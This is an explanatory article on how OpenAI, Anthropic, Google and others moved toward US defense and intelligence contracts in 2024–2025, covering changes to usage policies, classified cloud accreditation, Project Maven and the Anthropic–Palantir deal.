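# Frontier AI labs' turn to defense and intelligence work, 2024–2025

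## The labs, the Pentagon and the rules before 2024

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still publicly prohibited military use of its products. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Several labs had also adapted models for government customers, or offered them to federal agencies for a dollar or less.

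The labs may have turned to defense and intelligence work because they were racing against China or one another. They may also have wanted revenue, the government's goodwill, or some say in how armed forces use a technology that those forces were going to adopt anyway. One company can have all of these motives at once. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the labs sell, how they restrict its use, and what happened when Google first took on this kind of work in 2017.

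### What the labs sell

The labs' main product is the large language model (LLM). In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described LLMs as algorithmic systems that identify patterns in massive datasets and quickly produce humanlike outputs. Customers type into a chat window or connect their own software to the model through a programming interface. With access to tools, a model such as Anthropic's Claude can also carry out tasks as an agent, without a person directing each step.

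Militaries and spy agencies would use such a model mostly for office work. They collect far more material than their analysts can read. Ferris, testifying before the Senate Armed Services Committee, described language AI that translates and summarizes foreign communications and picks out the few relevant messages among thousands, so that people can spend their time on the hard judgments. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* names writing code and processing procurement orders as other possible uses, and reports signs that US military personnel were already using custom ChatGPT bots to get through paperwork.

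Office work and warfare are hard to separate, though. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that the Pentagon had found over 180 instances where generative AI could add value under human oversight. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that her examples included debugging software and speeding up the analysis of battle damage assessments. These assessments record what a strike hit, and commanders use them when deciding whether to strike again, so a model that does the clerical work of summarizing them is part of the targeting process.

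### Usage policies

A usage policy is a lab's rules on what customers may do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examines the policies of 30 developers. Developers make the rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's license, and they can respond to a violation by limiting the user's queries or closing the account. They can also train the model to refuse certain requests or run a filter over its output. A lab can change these technical measures and its policy independently.

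Enforcement is the weak point of these restrictions. Klyman cited a 2023 review of ten leading developers, which found that all ten published their restrictions but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A written rule may still deter violations, since most companies don't want to break a clear one, but outsiders have little means of checking.

A large customer can also negotiate its own terms. Klyman warned that a weapons manufacturer might obtain a permissive private contract while regulators and the public still believed that the published policy applied to everyone, though he documented no such contract. Something similar later happened openly with the Pentagon. The court found that by January 2026 the policy binding Anthropic's Pentagon partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A published policy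 is therefore much better evidence of a lab's public position than of what a particular customer may do.

### Routes onto classified networks

An intelligence analyst cannot paste a secret report into the public version of ChatGPT, so the model has to run where the data is kept, usually as part of another company's product. A cloud provider may host it on government-approved servers, or a defense contractor may build it into software that an agency already uses. Microsoft, a major defense contractor, resells OpenAI's tools, and the Pentagon used Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms.

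The cloud service first needs authorization under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets security baselines for the cloud services that federal agencies use. The Pentagon then adds its own requirements and authorizes the service for data up to a given Impact Level (IL). The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, sets out four levels.

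| Impact Level | Data it covers | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information without special controls | Over the cloud provider's internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Through a Pentagon access point |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Through a Pentagon access point |
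| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | On a government-only cloud, standalone or joined to Secret networks |

FedRAMP's Moderate baseline is the minimum for ordinary systems. National security systems and classified data up to Secret require the High baseline. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the Pentagon adds controls to that baseline before it authorizes a service at IL6. At IL4 and above, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other US persons. Missions above Secret follow separate rules.

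The company itself may also need clearance. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. A lab that wants classified work has to start long before it has a contract to announce, so the announcement date is a poor guide to when the lab decided to seek that work.

Once its model is running on a classified network, a lab may see very little and depends largely on the customer to follow its rules. DISA requires that the Pentagon be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only it controls. In Anthropic's case, the court found that the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, and called the policy "a purely contractual limit."

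### Project Maven

Google faced an early version of this argument before language models were commercially important. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The team's first task was to process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts had more footage than they could watch, and Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects in it and raise alerts. The Department of Defense said that year that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object and that the incoming data included millions of hours of video.

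Google won a part of the work that September. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes staff emails about what the company expected to gain. In them, Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the program's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She tied the project to the Pentagon's wider move to the cloud, where a contract worth $10 billion over ten years was coming up for bids. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, a benefit she called "priceless." The direct revenue was small for a company of Google's size, and the project was worth more as a way into the government cloud business, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

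The contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and did not name Google. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. In emails, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media took up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story of Google's Maven contract in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. But more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Fortune (2018), and about a dozen resigned. The letter, quoted in The Washington Times (2018), asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 700 academics signed their own letter, according to The Intercept (2018).

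On June 1 Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she conceded that the backlash had driven the decision. A week later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) stated publicly that Google would not support the use of AI for weaponized systems, a commitment included in its new AI principles. She added that Google would honor the existing contract and keep working with the military on cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and cloud services.

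The protest changed what Google itself would build, but the staff won much less than they had asked for. When the contract expired, another technology company took over the work, and Google agreed to let it run some of the workloads on ordinary Google Cloud services. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told employees about the arrangement in an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor.

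Google may also have made a second protest harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, recalled that it afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, by a Fortune reporter with the same surname). This is one former employee's view, but the mass layoffs and cost-cutting she also mentioned would have weakened the staff's bargaining position in any case.

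### The position in 2023

Five years later, two of the leading labs had policies banning military use. OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the policy in an appendix. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* had a similar clause for its freely downloadable model, and also banned espionage.

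OpenAI and Meta both placed the military ban under a heading about physical harm. Someone could have argued that the ban therefore allowed harmless work, such as translating a supply manual, though the natural reading of "military and warfare" rules out any use by a defense ministry. Outsiders don't know how strictly OpenAI would have applied the ban, because in 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it. Enforcement was also harder for Meta, because anyone can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use.

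Anthropic did not ban military customers as such. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective that September, prohibited using Claude to design weapons or other systems meant to cause loss of human life, or to track a person's location or communications without consent. It also barred businesses from using Claude for covert surveillance, a category that included "battlefield management applications." Under these rules, an army could have used Claude for payroll, but an intelligence agency would have had trouble using it for intelligence work. Google still had its 2018 pledge on weapons.

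The Pentagon was also holding back, for different reasons. In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima under the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to evaluate generative AI across the department. The Washington Times (2023) reported that some parts of the department had built their own models and were testing them under human supervision. But Hicks said most commercial systems built on language models were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require, among other things, that a system be reliable, traceable and governable. According to The Decoder, CDAO head Craig Martell warned at the DEF CON hacker conference against using language models without effective ways to validate them.

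CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) gives the reasons. Models hallucinated, producing false statements in fluent prose. They also had security vulnerabilities, nobody could adequately explain their outputs, and methods for testing the models were limited. The Pentagon itself was short of computing power and was buying software under procurement rules written for hardware. CDAO nonetheless recommended more pilots, and advised the department to rely on commercial products wherever they were adequate and keep its own research for the gaps. It also wanted to ensure that the Pentagon could license frontier models.

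That recommendation helps explain the labs' behavior. A handful of companies owned the most capable models, and at least two had started with a written ban. As the models improved, the Pentagon was going to ask for them. Part of the change in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from demand, which would have put pressure on the labs' policies even if no lab had been in a hurry to change them.

### What counts as racing

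Racing means putting speed ahead of caution to beat a rival. People use the word loosely about AI, and Maven involved several quite different contests.

Work justified the project by the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors," and wanted the department to move much faster. He was describing rivalry between states, which is mostly what Americans now mean when they talk about China. In her emails, Black called the bidding for Maven by Google, Amazon and other technology companies a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights." The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spoke of a global race to adopt AI and ranked the technology's importance with that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

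Adopting AI is a different contest from building it. A country can train the best models and still be slow to use them, and an army can make good use of models that are a year behind. A defense contract directly affects adoption, but it affects the development of more capable models only indirectly, through the money and political support it may bring the lab.

On this definition, competition counts as racing only if someone gives up some caution, so companies that bid against each other for contracts aren't necessarily racing. Officials can even cite a rival as a reason for care, as Hicks did in 2023 when she presented the Pentagon's "responsible approach" as part of how America would stay ahead of its competitors. A lab executive's mention of China when announcing a deal therefore doesn't by itself show that the lab is racing. Stronger evidence would be that the lab dropped a safeguard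 or cut short its testing because of what a rival was doing.

The published record of a defense deal can show what a lab allowed before and after, when it changed its rules, and the most the contract could pay, but it reveals much less about the lab's motives. Greene wrote that saving lives was the overarching intent of Google's Maven contract, and she may well have believed it, but her sales team was counting on $250 million a year. The public learned of that figure only because someone leaked the emails. Without such emails, the best available test is whether a lab gave up business to keep a limit, or dropped the limit, when its stated reasons conflicted with its commercial interest.

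## OpenAI removes its ban on military use, January 2024

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and dropped "military and warfare" from the activities it prohibited. It did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later. Within a week of the edit, OpenAI was openly discussing its work with the Pentagon.

### What changed in the text

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) was a long list of banned activities, with an entry for "high risk government decision-making" separate from the ban on military work and weapons development. The new policy relied more on general principles. Under one of them, customers could not "use our service to harm yourself or others." Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted its examples to The Intercept: developing or using weapons, injuring others, destroying property, and unauthorized activity that violates the security of a service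 or system.

The weapons ban survived and became slightly wider, since the old wording mentioned only the development of weapons. But OpenAI replaced its exclusion of all military work with a ban on particular kinds of harm. A defense ministry could now be a customer like any other, as long as its uses of the model avoided those harms.

| Task | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Processing procurement orders | Banned, on the natural reading | Allowed |
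| Summarizing intelligence reports | Banned | Probably allowed, but unclear for intercepted communications |
| Drawing up a list of targets | Banned | Unclear |
| Designing a weapon | Banned | Banned |

The revised policy allowed procurement paperwork because the paperwork itself injures no one. It may also have allowed orders for ammunition, since the examples Felix quoted covered developing and using weapons but not buying them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version now in force, also prohibits weapons procurement.

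In March 2023, before OpenAI removed its ban, Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes maps and satellite photos for the armed forces and spy agencies, told a conference that his agency was looking at ChatGPT. He hoped such tools would predict things a human analyst hadn't thought of. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out that two of OpenAI's rules seemed to prohibit this, one against military use and one against high-risk government decision-making. After the policy changed, Palazzolo suggested in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the military could use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data. OpenAI said its policy still did not allow "communications surveillance," but it was unclear whether this covered summarizing phone calls that an agency had already intercepted.

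Target lists are the hardest case for the harm rule. Read strictly, the rule forbids using a model to list people or buildings to strike, because such a list has no purpose except injury and destruction. Read narrowly, it allows this, because the model only sorts data, while an officer chooses the target and someone else fires. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* gave an example from Ukraine, where software analyzes large amounts of data and rapidly notifies artillery crews of nearby Russian targets. It's hard to say when data analysis in that process becomes the use of a weapon. Felix declined to say whether the harm rule covered all military use, which left the decision to OpenAI.

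### How OpenAI explained the change

OpenAI first presented the revision as a clarification. The company wrote in its changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. When The Intercept asked about the missing words, Felix replied that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and that weapons and injury were clear examples of harm.

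OpenAI did change much of the page. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for a project that tracks companies' terms, describes a reorganization into three lists: universal rules, rules for people building custom chatbots, and rules for the store that offers them. The note does not mention the military clause, which suggests that its removal was easy to miss. But a wish for readability doesn't explain why OpenAI cut "military and warfare": the phrase was short and clear, and the company kept weapons as an example.

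After The Intercept published its story, OpenAI gave reporters a better explanation. It said that some national security work fitted its mission and that it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Engadget that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old policy. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave an interview at Davos on January 16 for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it excluded uses that OpenAI wanted to see. She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

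DARPA (2023) had publicly announced the project, the AI Cyber Challenge, on August 9, 2023. It was a two-year competition to build systems that automatically find and fix flaws in important software, much of it open-source code used in power grids and factories. According to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to lend their expertise and give competitors access to their models. The prizes totaled almost $20 million. OpenAI had thus been a partner in a Pentagon project for five months while its policy banned military use.

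Few people would object to the DARPA project, and a ban that covers it is arguably badly drafted. An army also runs hospitals, payrolls and computer networks, and OpenAI could reasonably want to help with those without helping anyone fight. But the DARPA example justifies a much narrower change than the one OpenAI made. The company could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity. It could also have required its own approval for each military project, as it does under its current policy, which bars national security uses "without our review and approval." Instead, in January 2024 it removed the ban for all military work and relied on the harm rule to prevent harmful uses.

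### The first critics

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. She told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, whereas the old one had clearly banned such use. She saw this as a loss for safety because much warfare is lawful. Her reading is only partly right, because the new policy still prohibited developing weapons, which defense contractors can legally do. But it no longer banned military work that fell short of direct harm.

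Khlaaf also warned that models prone to bias and hallucination would make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. The risk depends on the task, since a false statement in a strike assessment could lead to deaths, while one in a travel claim wastes money. The old ban had prohibited both uses, but an officer could not easily tell from a general rule against harm which errors mattered.

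Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, objected to the timing. She called it "a notable moment" to delete the words, given what she described as the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) later found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

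Myers West also found the new language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix's refusal to define the harm rule supports her view that the language was vague. Enforcement was already doubtful under the old policy, though, since OpenAI had refused to discuss it in 2023. Removing the flat ban still made breaches harder for outsiders to identify, because what counts as harm is open to dispute.

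Lucy Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University who studies military technology, made the objection that best fits the policy's text. She said the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support operational infrastructure, as long as the work did not count as weapons development in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command-and-control systems around it. Her reading of the wording is correct, and an example came to light three months later. Her moral judgment is open to dispute, since on a broad enough view anyone who sells software to an army shares responsibility for its weapons.

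### The Microsoft route

In October 2023 Microsoft gave a presentation at a Pentagon AI training seminar hosted by the US Space Force in Los Angeles. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) describes the slides. Microsoft suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create images for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and coordinate artillery fire, airstrikes and troop movements. To recognize a column of tanks from the air, such a system needs many pictures of tank columns, and DALL-E could have produced artificial ones.

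Khlaaf doubted that it would work. She said models tend to become less accurate when developers train them on AI-generated material, and image generators of the time could not reliably draw the right number of fingers. Suchman expected OpenAI to distinguish between making training data and fighting, and called that distinction spurious, because "you're contributing to preparation for warfighting." The new wording left open whether OpenAI's tools could be used to make images that injure nobody themselves but train software that may help someone aim a weapon.

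Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department, and it pointed to its rule against developing or using weapons. That rule might not have applied, since Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would govern if the Pentagon used an OpenAI model through a Microsoft contract.

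This arrangement left a large gap in OpenAI's ban. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) incorporated its usage policies, so a company that bought directly from OpenAI had to follow them. An agency that bought from Microsoft had its contract with Microsoft. Yet OpenAI wrote in its 2023 policy that the rules applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services," which would seem to include Microsoft's customers. A Pentagon office using GPT-4 through Microsoft was therefore breaking the ban as OpenAI had worded it, although by Microsoft's account the ban did not apply to that office.

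In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI removed the ban, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that Microsoft would offer GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, to customers of Azure Government, its cloud service for public agencies. The Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that it would experiment with the models. Microsoft proposed fairly ordinary uses, such as answering research questions, writing code and summarizing field reports.

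The technical setup also made OpenAI's rules hard to enforce. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* explains that an agency's data stayed in the government cloud, and only its queries traveled over an encrypted network to models in the commercial cloud. Microsoft recommended that agencies apply to modify the content filters and the logging. Once Microsoft approved a request to turn logging off, it stored neither the prompts nor the answers, so nobody outside the agency could later check what its staff had asked.

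The first confirmed purchase of OpenAI tools by a US combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, also went through Microsoft. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) draws on a document of September 30, 2024, in which Africa Command explained why it wanted to buy Microsoft's cloud services without considering other vendors. The command listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential. It wrote that without Microsoft's AI tools, it would struggle to extract useful information from vast amounts of data, which could delay decisions.

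The purchase, worth less than $15 million, covered cloud services as well as OpenAI's software. Africa Command had a reason to exaggerate because it was seeking permission to skip a competition, and it gave little detail about how it would use the models. The document is therefore good evidence that a combatant command wanted the models, but not of how much it relied on them. OpenAI denied having any partnership with the command and left Microsoft to answer questions.

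Microsoft meanwhile obtained security approvals for its Azure OpenAI Service to handle more sensitive work. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), DISA approved the service for IL4 and IL5 in September 2024 and for the Secret level, IL6, in February 2025. Approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud also came in early 2025.

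### Whether the edit opened the door

The armed forces could already access OpenAI's models before the January 2024 edit. The DARPA project and the Azure service both started while the ban was in force. OpenAI was also among the companies that presented what they could offer the Pentagon at the October 2023 seminar. The edit largely brought OpenAI's policy into line with work that it and Microsoft had already begun.

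The edit mattered more for what OpenAI could do in its own name, since the ban had made it hard to sign a defense contract without contradicting its published rules. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. By the end of the year, it had published a statement on national security work and agreed to a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker.

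Felix and Makanju did not mention China or a competing lab when they explained the change in January. Semafor linked Silicon Valley's growing willingness to work with the Pentagon to tensions with China and the war in Ukraine, but it was describing the mood of the industry. OpenAI's commercial interest is clearer, because Microsoft, its largest investor, was already selling OpenAI's models to government agencies, and the ban was an obstacle to OpenAI doing the same. OpenAI dropped a safeguard, but that counts as racing only if a rival prompted it, and nothing the company said in January 2024 suggests that one did.

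## Anthropic opens Claude to intelligence agencies, June to November 2024

Anthropic changed its rules for government customers in June 2024, five months after OpenAI dropped its military ban. It kept most of its general restrictions and offered selected agencies separate contracts with looser terms. That November it partnered with Palantir and Amazon to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense staff who work with secret data.

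### The June exceptions

Anthropic's September 2023 policy made no special provision for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, added a clause on "certain governmental customers." The clause let Anthropic tailor its restrictions by contract to such a customer's mission and legal powers, if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had drawn up a set of exceptions. Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet were also now available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's service for government work.

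Anthropic did not name the agencies that qualified. It called them "carefully selected," and a help page listed some of the factors it would weigh, including an agency's willingness to stay in dialogue with the company. The usage policy clause did not specify a country, so Anthropic could in principle have made the same offer to an American ally's agencies.

The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis." Ordinary customers may not use Claude for this, as Anthropic confirmed in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent already ruled out much intelligence work. The company gave three examples of what agencies could now do: combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of possible military action.

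Anthropic justified the last example by saying that early warning opens "a window for diplomacy." A model might search thousands of reports about fuel deliveries and troop trains and flag that one country seems to be preparing to invade another. But a report on where an army is gathering can also be used to plan an attack on it. The general policy still banned "battlefield management applications," so an agency could use Claude to learn that an army was moving but not to direct the fighting against it. Anthropic did not explain how it would separate these uses when one report served both.

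Every other restriction stayed in place. The announcement listed those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and the help page also listed domestic surveillance. The policy itself was worded more loosely. In 2023 Anthropic had banned customers from using Claude to "utilize" weapons, but the weapons clause of June 2024 covered only producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. A separate rule against facilitating violence probably still covered firing a weapon. "Malicious" was also open to interpretation, since a government that hacks a foreign network under its own laws is unlikely to call the operation malicious.

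### The limit to AI Safety Level 2

Anthropic added that the exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The term comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to take stricter precautions as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) based the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's levels rank models by their potential to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

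A program that only plays chess is at ASL-1 because it poses no risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's example was a model that can provide information about biological weapons that a search engine can't, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

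ASL ratings don't measure the harm an intelligence agency could do with a model. If Claude wrongly linked a man to a terrorist group and a government killed him as a result, Claude would still be at ASL-2. Limiting the looser terms to ASL-2 models therefore did little to make intelligence work safer. The limit's main effect was to require a new decision before Anthropic offered agencies a much more capable model on those terms. In 2024 it didn't exclude any model Anthropic had released, because none was above ASL-2.

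That changed in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described Claude Opus 4 as the first model the company had released under ASL-3. Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it would keep intelligence agencies on weaker models or extend the exceptions to stronger ones. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By 2026 it was telling a court that its government terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, without mentioning any limit on the model's safety level.

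The ASL-2 limit for government customers probably lapsed, since agencies would have wanted the best models and Anthropic had described the restriction as temporary. But there is little evidence, and some of the government models may have stayed below ASL-3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that the 2026 version of the scaling policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic did drop the ASL-2 limit, it gave up a safeguard without telling the public, though nothing it published links the change to a competitor.

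### Claude on Palantir's platform

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced their partnership on November 7, 2024. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing large amounts of data, has mainly served government and defense customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*.

According to the joint release from Anthropic and Palantir, Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), the software in which officials would use Claude, and a computing environment that DISA had accredited at IL6, for data up to Secret. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, a service for running AI models. An analyst could therefore ask a question in AIP and have Claude answer it from classified files.

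Anthropic worked with two of the few companies that had IL6 accreditation, so it did not have to build and certify its own classified system. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic said it began building the partnerships, infrastructure and regulatory approvals for government work in 2023. That was before it had written the exceptions that intelligence agencies would need.

The companies listed fairly general tasks: processing large amounts of complex data, finding patterns and trends, reviewing documents, and helping officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations." The last comes closest to combat, since a time-sensitive situation could be a hostage crisis or a target about to drive away. The companies added that officials would keep their "decision-making authorities," which means that a person makes the decisions but doesn't limit what those decisions can be about.

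The release also went beyond the June exceptions, which covered only intelligence analysis, because its title referred to "Defense Operations". The two are compatible if defense agencies used Claude only for work that any customer could do, such as reviewing documents, and not for battlefield management. Later reporting fits the stated tasks. *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues) reported that Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. That description is very broad and leaves out what the customers decided based on those patterns.

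Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promoted the partnership by citing an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now giving "this same asymmetric AI advantage" to the US government and its allies. An insurer can usually correct a mistaken policy or absorb the loss, but that is not true of every mistake in intelligence work.

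Anthropic has since promoted itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks, a claim its chief executive made in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Scientific American likewise described Claude as the first large language model inside classified systems, "by public accounts." But Meyer (2024) reported in August 2024 that Microsoft and Palantir were combining their services for the US military and intelligence agencies, with GPT-4 and other OpenAI models running in classified environments. The companies had only announced this arrangement, and Microsoft's OpenAI service was still waiting for approval at the Secret level that November. Claude may well have been the first to go into use at that level, although Palantir had arranged to use OpenAI's models three months earlier.

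The two labs were therefore competing for the same customers through the same contractor. There is little sign that this competition made Anthropic less careful. It had written its exceptions two months before the Microsoft deal, and it did not loosen them publicly when it joined Palantir. Politics explains the timing even less well. The partners announced the deal two days after Donald Trump won the election, but Claude had been running in AIP since earlier that month, so they must have agreed on the work before they knew the result.

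Commerce is a more obvious motive. The release quoted Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, Kate Earle Jensen, on efficiency and better analysis. Amazon was the cloud provider and a key investor in Anthropic. In 2026, Amodei instead wrote that Anthropic had sought out defense work because of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He may have believed this all along, but he was writing during a dispute with the Pentagon, when he had good reason to stress the company's patriotism. The June 2024 announcement had also not named any rival country.

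### The safety community's reaction

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a company devoted to AI safety, and some people saw the Palantir deal as a betrayal of that purpose. Futurism wrote, "So much for putting safety first." AI safety researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that studies how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI) argued about the deal mainly in online forums. The surviving posts come from too few people to show what the wider community thought.

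Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the partnership in a post. He disclosed that he had shown it to the company before publishing, but said the views were his own. He wrote that Anthropic had been open with its staff about the deal and that it had not surprised him. He thought that anyone who took catastrophic risks from AI seriously had to engage with the US government, and that trying to keep the government from using AI was not a viable strategy.

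Hubinger was right that no single lab could have kept the government away from AI, since agencies could already get GPT-4 through Microsoft. His argument for engagement is weaker as a defense of this deal, because a lab can engage with governments without selling to their intelligence agencies. Anthropic was already doing so. It had given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing, and the institute had shared its results with its American counterpart. Justifying the Palantir partnership on safety grounds requires believing that a lab gains influence as a supplier that it couldn't get as an adviser.

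One reply objected that Hubinger's standing among safety researchers gave his justifications a lot of weight, so he owed people answers to hard questions. Another participant believed Anthropic's main business could wipe out humanity and thought working with the US military was far less risky. People who worried mostly about extinction could therefore condemn Anthropic without being much concerned about the Palantir deal.

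Forum users also discussed what the contract allowed. An Anthropic employee said they had checked internally that the partnership was still subject to the June terms, and quoted the help page, including its ban on domestic surveillance. This answered the immediate worry that Palantir had obtained a looser deal. But one critic pointed out that Anthropic had introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example," and took this to mean that it had described one exception and left itself free to grant others. Another reader took the same passage to mean that the listed bans applied whatever exceptions Anthropic granted. The text supports either reading, and only the contracts could have settled the matter.

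The critic also doubted that the agencies would obey the terms. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had revealed surveillance that went beyond the legal limits on spying on Americans, and US agencies had run disinformation campaigns on Facebook even though Facebook bans them. Probably few Anthropic employees had seen the contracts, and secrecy rules might stop those who had from discussing them with colleagues. The critic suggested that Anthropic could publish every exception it granted and have a few of its staff review how agencies used the models.

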